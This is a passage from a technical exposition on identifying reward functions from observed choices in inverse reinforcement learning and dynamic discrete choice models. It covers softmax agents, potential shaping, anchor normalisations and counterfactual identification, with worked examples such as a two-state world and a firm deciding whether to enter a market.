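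Setting generous upper limits on the demonstrators' losses helps keep the true reward function in the set, but the second recovery theorem also requires those limits to be within δ of losses that the demonstrators would actually incur under an acceptable reward function. The two experiments do not test this, because Kim and colleagues set every limit to 0.1. In the grid, they used the same limit for a demonstrator that knew one portal and one that knew all 20. This limit is also far too high for the simple shrinkage condition. An agent that can start in any of 400 cells visits at least 400 state-action pairs, so on the theorem's reward scale the condition would require a limit below 1/400, or 0.0025. The set may well have shrunk anyway, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

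When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by starting with generous values and reducing them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. The violations are of limited help because a constant reward never violates the constraints. Validation performance can help only if the observer has some other way to recognise good behaviour, such as a comparison between demonstrators. If the observer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a stated positive amount, this adds a linear inequality that no constant reward satisfies. If the limits are too strict, there may then be no reward that satisfies both them and the comparison, and the observer can tell from the empty set that something is wrong.

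## Rewards that explain noisy choices

An agent that follows the softmax rule takes every action now and then, and it takes the more valuable ones more often. Softmax behaviour gives the observer equations, whereas optimal behaviour gave an inequality for each action the agent passed over. Cao and colleagues solved the equations to find every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

They use the maximum-entropy version of the model, in which the agent collects a bonus for variety on top of its reward. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of the agent's choice probabilities,

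H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summing over the actions a

With two actions, the entropy is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same action, 0.50 for one that splits its choices 80–20, and 0.69 for an even split. The noise scale λ is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

### From choice probabilities to rewards

The value function V now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. For an agent that chooses its probabilities as well as possible,

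Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

where E averages over the states s′ that action a may lead to from s. The second line takes the place of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It exceeds the largest action value by at most log k when there are k actions.

Since the sum in the softmax rule equals exp V(s), the rule simplifies to π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

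log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows the choice probabilities, the transitions and γ, but not V, and any V is consistent with what the observer knows. If we choose any number V(s) for each state and define r by the last formula, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, log Σ exp Q(s, a) equals V(s), as the definition of V requires.

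This reward function has no other value function. If two candidates for V differ by at most d, applying the two equations to them gives results that differ by at most γd. Two different solutions would therefore have to be closer together than they are, which is impossible. So each V gives exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour, and every such reward function comes from some V.

### Three rewards for the same behaviour

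Suppose that the agent in the two-state world moves on 80% of its visits to A and stays on 80% of its visits to B, with γ = 0.9. The formula becomes

r(A, stay) = −1.61 + 0.1 V(A)

r(A, move) = −0.22 + V(A) − 0.9 V(B)

r(B, stay) = −0.22 + 0.1 V(B)

r(B, move) = −1.61 + V(B) − 0.9 V(A)

where −0.22 and −1.61 are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives three members of the feasible set.

| Reward function | r(A, stay) | r(A, move) | r(B, stay) | r(B, move) | V(A) | V(B) |
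|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving is worth 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 8.80 | 9.53 |
| Only the state matters | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 16.09 | 17.63 |

An agent picks one of two actions 80% of the time when that action's value is higher by log 4, or 1.39. All three reward functions produce this difference. Under the first, V is zero, so the action values are the rewards, and −0.22 exceeds −1.61 by 1.39. Under the second, moving out of A has a value of 0.9 × 9.53 = 8.57, and staying has a value of −0.73 + 0.9 × 8.80 = 7.19. Under the third, the two actions in A have the same immediate reward, but 0.9 × 17.63 exceeds 0.9 × 16.09 by 1.39. In B, all three give the same difference in favour of staying.

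The three agents have very different motives. The first gives no thought to the future and dislikes whatever it rarely does. The second likes staying in B, dislikes staying in A and doesn't mind moving. The third cares only about which state it is in. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so the observer also has to set a level, here r(A) = 0, to get a single reward function of this third kind.

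A reward on states alone can explain this behaviour only because the agent heads for B equally often from both states. If it stayed in B on 70% of its visits, its behaviour in A would still imply that V(B) exceeds V(A) by 1.54, but its behaviour in B would imply a difference of only 0.94, and no reward on states alone could explain both. The other two kinds of reward function exist whatever the probabilities are.

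The first reward function contains neither γ nor the transitions. With r = log π and V = 0, the formula holds in any environment and for any discount factor, including γ = 0. Softmax behaviour in one environment therefore can't show whether an agent looks ahead at all. This argument gives a short proof, for softmax choices, of Magnac and Thesmar's result that some rewards fit the behaviour whatever the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) starts from that result.

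Some IRL methods end up with this reward function or something close to it. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. Kang examines adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. The method trains a classifier to tell the agent's steps from an imitator's, while the imitator learns to fool the classifier. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly and the transitions are deterministic, the classifier's learned score is log π(a | s). The observer could have obtained this score by counting the agent's choices, and still needs further assumptions to turn it into the agent's reward.

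### Potential shaping

Subtracting one member of the feasible set from another removes log π. If D is the difference between their value functions, the difference between the rewards is D(s) − γE[D(s′)]. Writing Φ for −D turns this into

γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learning program extra rewards for progress without changing which policies are optimal. It works because the extra rewards cancel along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

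[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping changes the total reward of every path from the same starting state by the same amount, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a different path. In the table, shaping the first reward function with Φ(A) = −16.09 and Φ(B) = −17.63 gives the third.

Cao and colleagues show that shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves a softmax agent's behaviour the same in a fixed environment, as long as rewards depend only on the state and action. An optimal agent's behaviour also stays the same under many other changes to the reward.

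Some quantities can be determined even when the reward can't. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the fact that shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state. Leaving out the entropy bonuses, a policy that moves from A to B and stays there earns −2.23, 6.57 or 13.86 under the three reward functions. Staying in A for ever earns −16.09, −7.30 or 0, so the first policy is better by 13.86 in each case. An observer who only wants to compare policies can therefore use log π in place of the reward, provided that the transitions and discount factor are the same as when the agent was acting.

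The feasible set is flat because r changes linearly with V, and it has one dimension for each state because different choices of V give different r. If two choices gave the same r, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s′)] everywhere. The largest absolute value of D would then be at most 0.9 times itself, so D would have to be zero. In the two-state world, the set is a plane in the four-dimensional space of reward functions. No single reward is bounded. For instance, r(A, stay) = −1.61 + 0.1 V(A) can take any value because V(A) can.

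If the observer doesn't know the noise scale, the formula becomes

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

and every positive λ fits. This normally adds one dimension to the set. A person who picks the better of two options 80% of the time may care a little and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly. Under the reward on states alone, B is worth 1.54λ more than A, so the observer knows the direction of the preference but not its size. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting λ = 1 and measuring rewards in those units. A claim that one person cares twice as much as another then depends on the assumption that both are equally noisy.

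### Hidden bonuses and the Hotz–Miller inversion

Economists derive the same set from dynamic discrete choice models, in which each action carries a hidden bonus or penalty called a shock. Gumbel shocks centred on zero can replace the entropy bonus because the agent tends to take an action when that action's shock is favourable. Kang calculates that the shock to action a averages −log π(a | s) when the agent takes that action.

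In state A, for example, the shock to staying averages zero over all visits, but it averages 1.61 on the 20% of visits when the agent stays, because it takes a large shock to make staying worthwhile. On the visits when the agent moves, the shock to moving averages 0.22. Over all visits, the shock to the chosen action therefore averages 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80–20 split.

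Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, set out the assumptions behind the standard version, which goes back to Rust. The researcher observes everything relevant to the choice except the shocks. Each shock adds to the reward of its action, and the researcher knows the shocks' distribution. Given the current state and action, the shocks do not affect the next state.

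In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proved that in such a model the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the action values there, and vice versa. For Gumbel shocks, this Hotz–Miller inversion takes the form

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Choosing one action 80% of the time and the alternative 20% of the time implies that their values differ by 1.39 (ln 4). The overall level of the action values remains unknown in each of the n states, and these n unknown levels explain the non-identification results of Rust and of Magnac and Thesmar. Cao and colleagues, who parameterise the missing levels by V, note that Magnac and Thesmar's result is similar to theirs.

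### A plane inside a cone

Eliminating V(A) and V(B) from the four equations for the two-state world leaves two equations in the rewards alone:

r(A, stay) = 0.1 r(A, move) + 0.9 r(B, stay) − 1.39

r(B, move) + 0.9 r(A, move) = 1.9 r(B, stay) − 1.39

An agent that always moves in A and always stays in B gave the same expressions without the −1.39, and with "at most" in place of the equals sign. An observer of optimal behaviour learns that deviating would leave the agent no better off, while an observer of softmax behaviour also learns how much worse off it would be.

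The two inequalities leave a cone with all four dimensions of the reward space, while the two equations leave only a plane within it. If the observer learned that r(A, stay) = 0 and r(B, stay) = 1, the equations would fix the other rewards at r(A, move) = 4.86 and r(B, move) = −3.86, but the inequalities would still allow a wide range of values for both. Doubling all the rewards keeps them in the cone but takes them off the plane, because it changes the choice frequencies.

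This extra information depends entirely on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose the agent takes the better of two actions 80% of the time and the other by accident the rest of the time, regardless of how much reward the accident loses. The 80% figure then reflects the agent's error rate. It shows which action is better but not by how much, so the feasible set is again a full-dimensional region.

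Under other shock distributions, the observed choices do imply a size for the action-value differences, but that size depends on the distribution. The table compares the differences implied by Gumbel shocks with those implied by normal shocks of the same standard deviation.

| Frequency of the better action | Difference with Gumbel shocks | Difference with normal shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
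| 99% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The two agree fairly well about common choices and less well about rare ones, which are also the hardest to count accurately. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that in a problem with many steps, the distribution also describes the agent's uncertainty about future payoffs, and so affects the value of waiting for a favourable shock. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) adds that researchers rely on the assumed distribution twice, first to estimate payoffs and again to predict behaviour after a change.

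Researchers can let the noise distribution vary along with the rewards instead of assuming it. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that Andriy Norets and Xun Tang did this in 2014 and derived sharp bounds on the distribution and the rewards. Nicholas Buchholz, Matthew Shum and Haiqing Xu later recovered the distribution exactly, but they assumed a continuous state variable and rewards that are linear in the unknown parameters.

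### Two kinds of softmax agent

Skalse and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards that depend on the next state and to a second softmax agent alongside the maximum-entropy one. This second agent, which they call Boltzmann-rational, applies the softmax rule to action values computed as if it would act optimally from the next step on, so it doesn't plan for its own later mistakes. The maximum-entropy agent accounts for the variation in its later choices and counts it as a benefit.

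They prove that, for both agents, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Next-state redistribution is any change to r(s, a, s′) that preserves its average over the next states for each state and action.

The same transformations of the reward leave behaviour unchanged in both models, but a given policy can still lead to different feasible sets. In the example so far, the sets coincide because the agent takes its more frequent action 80% of the time in both states. Suppose it instead stayed or moved with equal probability in B. The constant in the first of the two equations would still be −1.39 for the Boltzmann-rational agent, but it would be −0.96 for the maximum-entropy agent. The maximum-entropy agent also values the variety of its choices in B, so a smaller difference in rewards is enough to explain why it goes there. An observer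 who assumed the wrong model would therefore infer a plane with the correct dimension but in the wrong position.

Redistribution is easiest to see when an action can fail. Suppose that pressing "move" in A takes the agent to B with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in A. A reward of 0 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 1 for arriving and −9 for failing, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. The agent decides before it knows whether the move will succeed, so only the average affects its choice. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it dislikes failed moves or is indifferent to them.

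If a transition can't occur, its reward can be any number. In the original two-state world, where moves never fail, a reward that depends on the next state consists of eight numbers, four of which belong to impossible transitions. The observer still has only two choice probabilities, so six dimensions remain free, four from redistribution and two from shaping. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution changes nothing, and the earlier plane contains every reward that fits.

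A softmax agent takes every action with positive probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, and unlimited recordings reveal its policy in all of them. The recordings still leave the rewards for transitions it can never reach completely unconstrained, unlike the rewards in states that an optimal agent could reach but doesn't visit.

### Anchor actions

Economists usually arrive at a single reward function by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. This anchor action can differ between states, and they often set its reward to zero. The assumption fixes n rewards, one per state, which is exactly the number needed to determine the rest.

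The proof that this is enough uses the formula for the feasible set. Let a₀ be the anchor action in state s, with a reward of 0. The formula then gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)]

where E averages over the next states that the anchor action leads to. There is one such equation for each state, with one unknown for each state. To solve them, the observer can start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round reduces the largest error by at least the factor γ. With γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the original error remains after 50 rounds. The error can shrink to zero from every starting point only if there is a single solution. Once the observer has V, the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

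The term −log π(a₀ | s) is large when the agent rarely takes a₀, the action known to have reward 0. The agent must then have better options, so the state is valuable. If moving is the anchor action in the two-state world, the equations are V(A) = 0.22 + 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = 1.61 + 0.9 V(A). The solution is V(A) = 8.80 and V(B) = 9.53, which gives the second reward function in the table.

If "stay" is the anchor instead, moving from A to B is worth 13.86 and moving back is worth −13.86. The agent passes up the reward of 13.86 on one visit in five, but it can collect the reward at the next step, and a delay of one step reduces its value by only a tenth, or 1.39. The behaviour is the same, but the stakes look 19 times as large as they do when moving is worth 0.

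Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea by fixing a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state at a known value, using any weights the researcher chooses. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor. In the example, equal weights and an average of zero give the better action in each state a reward of 0.69 and the other a reward of −0.69.

They also give a direct way to calculate the anchored reward. With log π treated as the reward, it is the value of taking an action once and the anchor action ever after, minus the value of taking the anchor action from the start. For staying in A, with moving as the anchor, the two values are −9.53 and −8.80, so the anchored reward is −0.73, as before.

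### Is an anchor harmless?

Kang calls this assumption "a normalization, not a restriction" because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. Aguirregabiria and colleagues, however, write that setting one option's payoff to zero is harmless in static models but "not innocuous" in dynamic ones.

The practice seems safe because it is harmless in the static case. If γ = 0, adding 5 to every reward in state B doesn't change the agent's choices, since the agent in B compares only the actions available there. If the agent looks ahead, the same addition makes B more valuable, and the agent in A will move there more often. Setting the anchor's reward to zero in both states therefore means assuming that the action has the same reward in A as in B, which may be false.

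Aguirregabiria and colleagues give an example from Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki's work on firms that enter and leave a market. The firm's choices don't separately identify the cost of entry, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value it recovers on leaving, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. Suppose entry costs 10, operating costs 1 per period, the scrap value is 6, and γ = 0.9. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero will estimate an entry cost of 4 and an operating cost of 1.6. The estimated entry cost is net of the 6 that the firm will recover, and the extra 0.6 per period is the cost of having that money tied up.

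Both descriptions imply the same behaviour. A firm that enters, operates for two periods and then leaves has a discounted net cost of 7.04 under either. But the researcher's figure for the entry cost is less than half the true one. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that such a convention does not distort predictions about the effect of adding a known amount to profits, but predictions about the effect of new transition probabilities or a new discount factor may even have the wrong sign.

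Kang is right that the anchor rules out no behaviour. For any softmax policy, exactly one member of the feasible set gives the anchor action a reward of zero, so data on the policy can't refute the assumption. *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for the estimation software econirl, warns that a wrong anchor payoff yields a reward that fits the observed policy but isn't the agent's own.

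Whether the anchor is a normalisation or a restriction depends on what the researcher does with the result. It is a normalisation when the researcher compares two policies in the same environment, because the advantage of one over the other is the same for every reward function in the identified set, but it is a restriction when the researcher reports the entry cost, which varies across the set. Gao proves that a quantity that varies with the normalisation can't be point identified for every true parameter value, and considers it ill-posed to choose a normalisation and then report such a quantity as identified.

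### Estimators that use an anchor

In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) want to recover the exact reward function so that they can simulate changes such as a new coupon offer. They therefore assume that the anchor action's true reward is known in every state. They acknowledge that someone who only needs a reward function compatible with the policy can choose any anchor action and assign any value to its reward.

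Their method trains a model of Q, which can be a neural network, to minimise the sum of two losses. The first is small when the softmax of Q predicts the observed choices, and it determines the differences in Q between actions. The second is the squared error in the Bellman equation, counted only when the agent took the anchor action, and it determines the level of Q in each state. Together they determine Q, as in the proof above, but without an estimate of the transition probabilities, which is hard to obtain when there are very many states.

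However, a recording shows only one next state for each step, so a simple squared error counts random variation in the next state as error in Q. Kang's lecture note gives this excess as γ² times the variance of the next state's value, and more data doesn't remove it. Kang and colleagues correct for it by training a second function at the same time. They prove that the combined procedure converges to the true Q, with a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√N for N observations.

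In simulations of the bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matches or outperforms existing ones. Because the data are simulated, the researchers can supply the correct anchor reward. The results show how precise the method is when the anchor is right, but not how much error a wrong anchor would cause. With real buses, treating replacement as an anchor with the same payoff at every mileage would assume that a nearly new engine has no more resale value than a worn-out one. Replacement is also rare, which leaves few observations for the second loss.

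Van der Laan and colleagues compare policies in the observed environment without a normalisation. They use one only when the target is the reward itself or something that depends on its level. They estimate log π with any method that predicts choices, then correct for the bias that flexible methods introduce. The resulting confidence intervals are valid if the estimates meet stated accuracy conditions. When a normalisation is used, the interval allows for sampling error but not for a mistake in the normalisation. In the entry example, more data would narrow the interval around an entry cost of 4, even though the true cost is 10.

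## What a set of rewards predicts when the environment changes

A counterfactual is a prediction of behaviour or welfare after a stated change to the environment. It is identified if every reward function in the identified set leads to the same prediction. These reward functions all predict the observed behaviour in the old environment, but their predictions may differ after the change.

### The two-state world with its buttons swapped

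Suppose someone rewires the two-state world so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" keeps it where it is. The agent knows about the change, and its reward for pressing each button in each state remains the same. How often will it now press "stay" in A?

In the old world it pressed "stay" on 20% of its visits to A, so the log-odds were log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. Let D be V(B) − V(A) in the old world. Pressing "stay" left the agent in A instead of B, which cost it 0.9D in future value. The immediate reward for "stay" must therefore exceed the reward for "move" by −1.386 + 0.9D. In the new world "stay" leads to B, so the future counts in its favour. Solving the Bellman equations for the new world shows that B is still worth D more than A, although this holds only because the agent used to head for B equally often from both states. The new log-odds of "stay" in A are

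−1.386 + 0.9D + 0.9D = −1.386 + 1.8D

The three reward functions derived earlier from this agent's noisy choices have different values of D, so they lead to different predictions.

| Reward function | D | Probability of "stay" in A, old world | Probability of "stay" in A, new world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Moving is worth 0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Only the state matters | 1.54 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

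The first agent, whose reward depends only on the buttons, presses them as before and now spends 80% of its time in A. The third agent now presses the opposite buttons and still spends 80% of its time in B.

D can be any number, so even with unlimited data from the old environment, the unrestricted set allows any probability strictly between 0 and 1 that the agent will press "stay" in A. The data still imply that the probabilities of "stay" in A and B must sum to 1, because the log-odds in B are 1.386 − 1.8D, the negative of the log-odds in A.

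An assumption about the rewards can narrow the prediction. If the observer assumes that the rewards for the two buttons differ by at most 0.5 within each state, then D lies between about 0.98 and 2.10, and the probability of "stay" in A lies between 0.60 and 0.92. More generally, a limit of L on the difference puts the log-odds between 1.386 − 2L and 1.386 + 2L. The observer can conclude that the agent will press "stay" more often than not if L is below 0.69. With L = 1, the probability lies between 0.35 and 0.97, so the observer can no longer conclude this. The old data can't help to choose L, because some reward functions that depend only on the state, for which L = 0, also fit them.

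### Known bonuses and percentage changes

A different change leaves the buttons as they were and gives the agent a bonus of 1 each time it stays in A. Every reward function in the set, including these three, predicts that the agent will then stay on 49% of its visits to A, up from 20%, and on 74% of its visits to B, down from 80%.

The rewards in the set predict the same behaviour after a bonus is added because any two of them differ by potential shaping. Adding the same bonus to both doesn't change their difference, and since the transitions are also unchanged, that difference still has no effect on behaviour. Rewiring the buttons changes the transitions, so this argument no longer holds. According to the econirl documentation, a shaping term contains the average of Φ over the possible next states. The difference between two rewards in the set contains the average under the old transitions,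 but it would need to contain the average under the new ones to have no effect on behaviour in the new environment.

Reward functions in the set can also give different predictions when a reward changes by a percentage, even if the transitions stay the same. Suppose the observer wants to predict what happens if the reward for staying in B doubles. That reward is −0.22, 0.73 or 1.54 under the three reward functions, so doubling it lowers the reward under the first and raises it under the other two. The predicted probability of staying in B, originally 80%, becomes 73%, 94% or 99% respectively, so the observer can't tell whether it would rise or fall.

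### Which counterfactuals are identified

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test. Choose any action J as a reference. Let r_a list the rewards for action a in every state, and let P_a hold the transition probabilities for that action. The reward functions that fit the observed behaviour are those that satisfy

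r_a = M_a r_J + b_a for every other action a

where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

and b_a depends only on the transitions, the discount factor and the observed choice probabilities. The rewards of the reference action are free and, like those of an anchor action, determine all the others.

An equation of the same form holds after the change, with the new rewards, transitions and choice probabilities. Substituting the old equation into the new one expresses the new choice probabilities in terms of r_J. The new behaviour is identified if and only if r_J drops out. Many changes have the form

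new r_a = H_a r_a + g_a

where the researcher chooses the matrices H_a and the lists of bonuses g_a. For these, r_J drops out exactly when

H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J for every other action a

where M̃_a is M_a computed with the new transitions.

The bonuses g_a do not appear in this condition, so a known bonus never prevents identification. If only the transitions change, every H is the identity matrix and the condition becomes M_a = M̃_a. The swapped world does not satisfy this condition. With "move" as the reference action, the weights on r(A, move) and r(B, move) in the equation for r(A, stay) are 0.526 and 0.474 in the old world, but 10 and −9 in the new one.

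The reward functions that fit the observed behaviour all agree on how much better one policy is than another in the old environment. For instance, always pressing "stay" from A earns 7.30 less than always pressing "move". Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that when a counterfactual is identified, the new behaviour depends on the rewards only through such differences between always taking one action and always taking another. After the buttons are swapped, the new behaviour depends on the difference in the new environment, and the reward functions disagree on whether that is −7.30, −0.38 or +7.30.

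The condition involves only the transitions, the discount factor and the proposed change, so a researcher can check it before estimating any rewards. The table gives the results for the most common changes.

| Change | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiply all rewards by the same known number | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states and other transitions as they were | Yes |
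| Change some rewards by a percentage | Rarely |
| Give one group another group's rewards for only some of the actions | No |
| Give one group another group's rewards for all actions | Yes, if both groups face the same transitions |
| Add an action | Only if its rewards and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing actions |
| Change the transitions or the discount factor | Only if M_a stays the same |

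Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider changes that combine existing rewards linearly and add known amounts. They prove that the only such changes identified under all possible transitions are adding known bonuses, multiplying all rewards by the same factor, and adding the same amount to every reward. The last does not affect behaviour.

A percentage change in rewards permits identification only if it is the same for all actions within each state, and even then the transitions usually have to satisfy further restrictions. If the percentage is different in every state, identification requires that the agent's actions do not affect the next state, which would make the problem static.

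John Rust used his model of Harold Zurcher's decisions to predict how often Zurcher would replace engines at different replacement costs. If the price of a new engine rises by $500, the prediction is identified as long as the researcher can convert dollars into the model's units of reward. But if higher wages for mechanics raise replacement costs by 10%, the prediction is not identified, because the size of the increase depends on the original cost, which is unknown. Rust could still make this prediction because he assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to operate, so the prediction is only as reliable as those assumptions.

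Static models allow more predictions. If γ = 0, or if actions don't affect the next state, every M_a is the identity matrix and changes in the transitions don't prevent prediction. Percentage changes in rewards still can, because a choice between two options shows only the difference between their rewards, and 10% of one reward depends on its level.

### Parametric assumptions and welfare

Most applied studies give the reward a specific functional form. Kalouptsidi and colleagues split the state into a part that the agent influences, such as whether a firm is already in the market, and a part that it doesn't, such as demand. The reward is the sum of a fixed term, which doesn't vary with demand, and a term that depends on demand through a known variable and unknown coefficients. If demand varies enough, the data identify the coefficients but not the fixed term.

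Assuming a functional form for the rewards makes it possible to predict behaviour after some changes in the transitions. For example, a researcher who accepts the functional form can work out how firms would respond if demand became more volatile, a question with no single answer when the rewards can take any form. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions of this type are identified because of the assumed functional form, if that form is correct.

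Predicting how a change in rewards affects the agent's welfare requires more information than predicting how it affects behaviour. Adding a reward of 1 for each stay in A raises the value of being in A by 1.12 and the value of being in B by 0.75, whichever reward function in the set is true. If every reward doubles, the observer can still predict the agent's behaviour but not the change in its value, which depends on the unknown original value. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identified behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for an identified change in welfare, and that both are identified when the change consists of adding known bonuses.

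They also test how much this matters with data on American farmland. Paul Scott had modelled landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero so that he could estimate the model. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use the resale price of land as a measure of its value to the owner, which provides the missing information about levels. Given this assumption about the land market, they reject Scott's assumption that those switching costs are zero.

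The rejected model is still just as good for predicting how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. That counterfactual is identified, so the prediction is the same with or without the zeros. But the two versions predict opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertiliser.

### The size of the set of predictions

When a counterfactual is not identified, the observer can still ask which behaviours are possible. This is the subject of the 2026 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, which has only two authors in common with the 2021 one. It begins with the polyhedron of reward functions that satisfy three kinds of conditions:

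- the equations above, which ensure that the reward function fits the observed behaviour;
- any equalities the researcher assumes, for example that a cost is the same in all states;
- any inequalities the researcher assumes, for example that a cost is not negative.

With n states and d independent equalities, this polyhedron has n − d dimensions. Each reward function in it implies exactly one policy in the new environment, and these policies make up the identified set of new behaviours. Since a small change in the reward leads to a small change in the policy, this set is connected. It is therefore either a single point or a continuum, which may be curved.

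Its dimension can be much smaller than that of the polyhedron. For changes of the form considered above, and without assumed equalities, the dimension is the rank of the matrix formed by stacking

H_a M_a − M̃_a H_J

for all actions a other than J. The rank counts the independent directions in which varying the free rewards would alter the new behaviour. If it is zero, the matrix itself is zero and we are back to the condition for point identification. Assumed equalities can lower the dimension further. Inequalities can cut the set down but don't change its dimension.

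In the swapped world the matrix is M_stay − M̃_stay, with rows (−9.47, 9.47) and (9.47, −9.47). The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. The reward functions that fit form a plane, but the behaviours they predict form a curve, as the formula in D showed. Reporting only that each probability can be anything between 0 and 1 would give an outer set, because it leaves out the constraint that the two probabilities sum to 1.

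If a change in the environment alters only L rewards and leaves the reference action alone, the set of possible new behaviours has at most L dimensions. For example, a bus model with 90 mileage levels has a 90-dimensional reward set, but if only the reward for keeping the engine at one mileage changes by a percentage, the possible new behaviours form at most a curve.

The researcher may want to predict a single number, such as the share of time the agent will spend in B. If this number depends continuously on the reward and the policy, its identified set is an interval, because the set of new behaviours is connected. The ends of the interval are found by minimising and maximising the number over all reward functions in the polyhedron and the new policies they imply. These two problems are not linear programs, because the new policy is a nonlinear function of the reward. A solver that stopped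 at a local optimum that was not global would make the interval too narrow.

### A subsidy for entering a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated firm whose true payoffs they know. In each period the firm is either in a market or out of it, and it earns nothing while out. A firm in the market earns a variable profit of 2 when demand is low and 4 when demand is high, and pays a fixed cost of 0.5. Entering costs 5, and a firm that leaves recovers a scrap value of 4.5. Demand stays at its current level with probability 0.75, the discount factor is 0.9, and the hidden shocks follow a Gumbel distribution.

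When the government pays 20% of the entry cost, the long-run probability that the firm is active falls by 6.4 percentage points. The subsidy makes entry more attractive, but it also makes leaving more attractive because coming back later is cheaper. In this example, the second effect is stronger.

A researcher who sees only the firm's choices doesn't know the entry cost, so the subsidy is a percentage change of an unknown amount. The study considers three sets of restrictions, added one after another:

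1. Being out is worth nothing, the fixed cost and the entry cost are not negative, and the researcher knows the variable profits from other data.
2. A firm in the market earns at least as much when demand is high as when it is low. The entry cost is at least as large as one period's profit after fixed costs, and no larger than the expected discounted profit from staying in the market for ever.
3. The scrap value does not depend on demand.

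The table shows the long-run effects of the subsidy.

| Outcome | True change | Restriction 1 | Restrictions 1 and 2 | Restrictions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
| Value of the firm | 0.951 | 0 to 1.823 | 0.449 to 1.823 | 0.639 to 1.823 |

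The first set of restrictions already rules out an increase in activity. It doesn't rule out a change of zero, because the entry cost might be zero, and a 20% change would then leave it at zero. The second set excludes that case and determines the sign of all three effects.

The lower end of the first row stays at −0.124 throughout because the parameters that produce it satisfy all three sets of restrictions. If we add an amount c to both the entry cost and the scrap value, and subtract 0.1c from the fixed cost, the firm's choices don't change. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier example of a firm with an entry cost of 10. The fixed cost can't fall below zero, so c can be at most 5. At that limit, the firm has an entry cost of 10, a scrap value of 9.5 and no fixed cost. The subsidy is worth 2 to this firm instead of 1, and the predicted effect is about twice the true one. At the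 other end, entry must cost at least one period's profit, so the entry cost stays above 3.3 and the subsidy is worth at least 0.67.

Researchers usually avoid the interval by adopting a convention. If they set the fixed cost to zero, they get the extreme case just described and predict a fall of 12.4 points. If they set the scrap value to zero, c is −4.5, the estimated entry cost is 0.5, and the subsidy is worth only a tenth of its true value. If firms in another market recovered more on leaving than they had paid to enter, setting the scrap value to zero would make the estimated entry cost negative, and a subsidy would act as a charge in the model.

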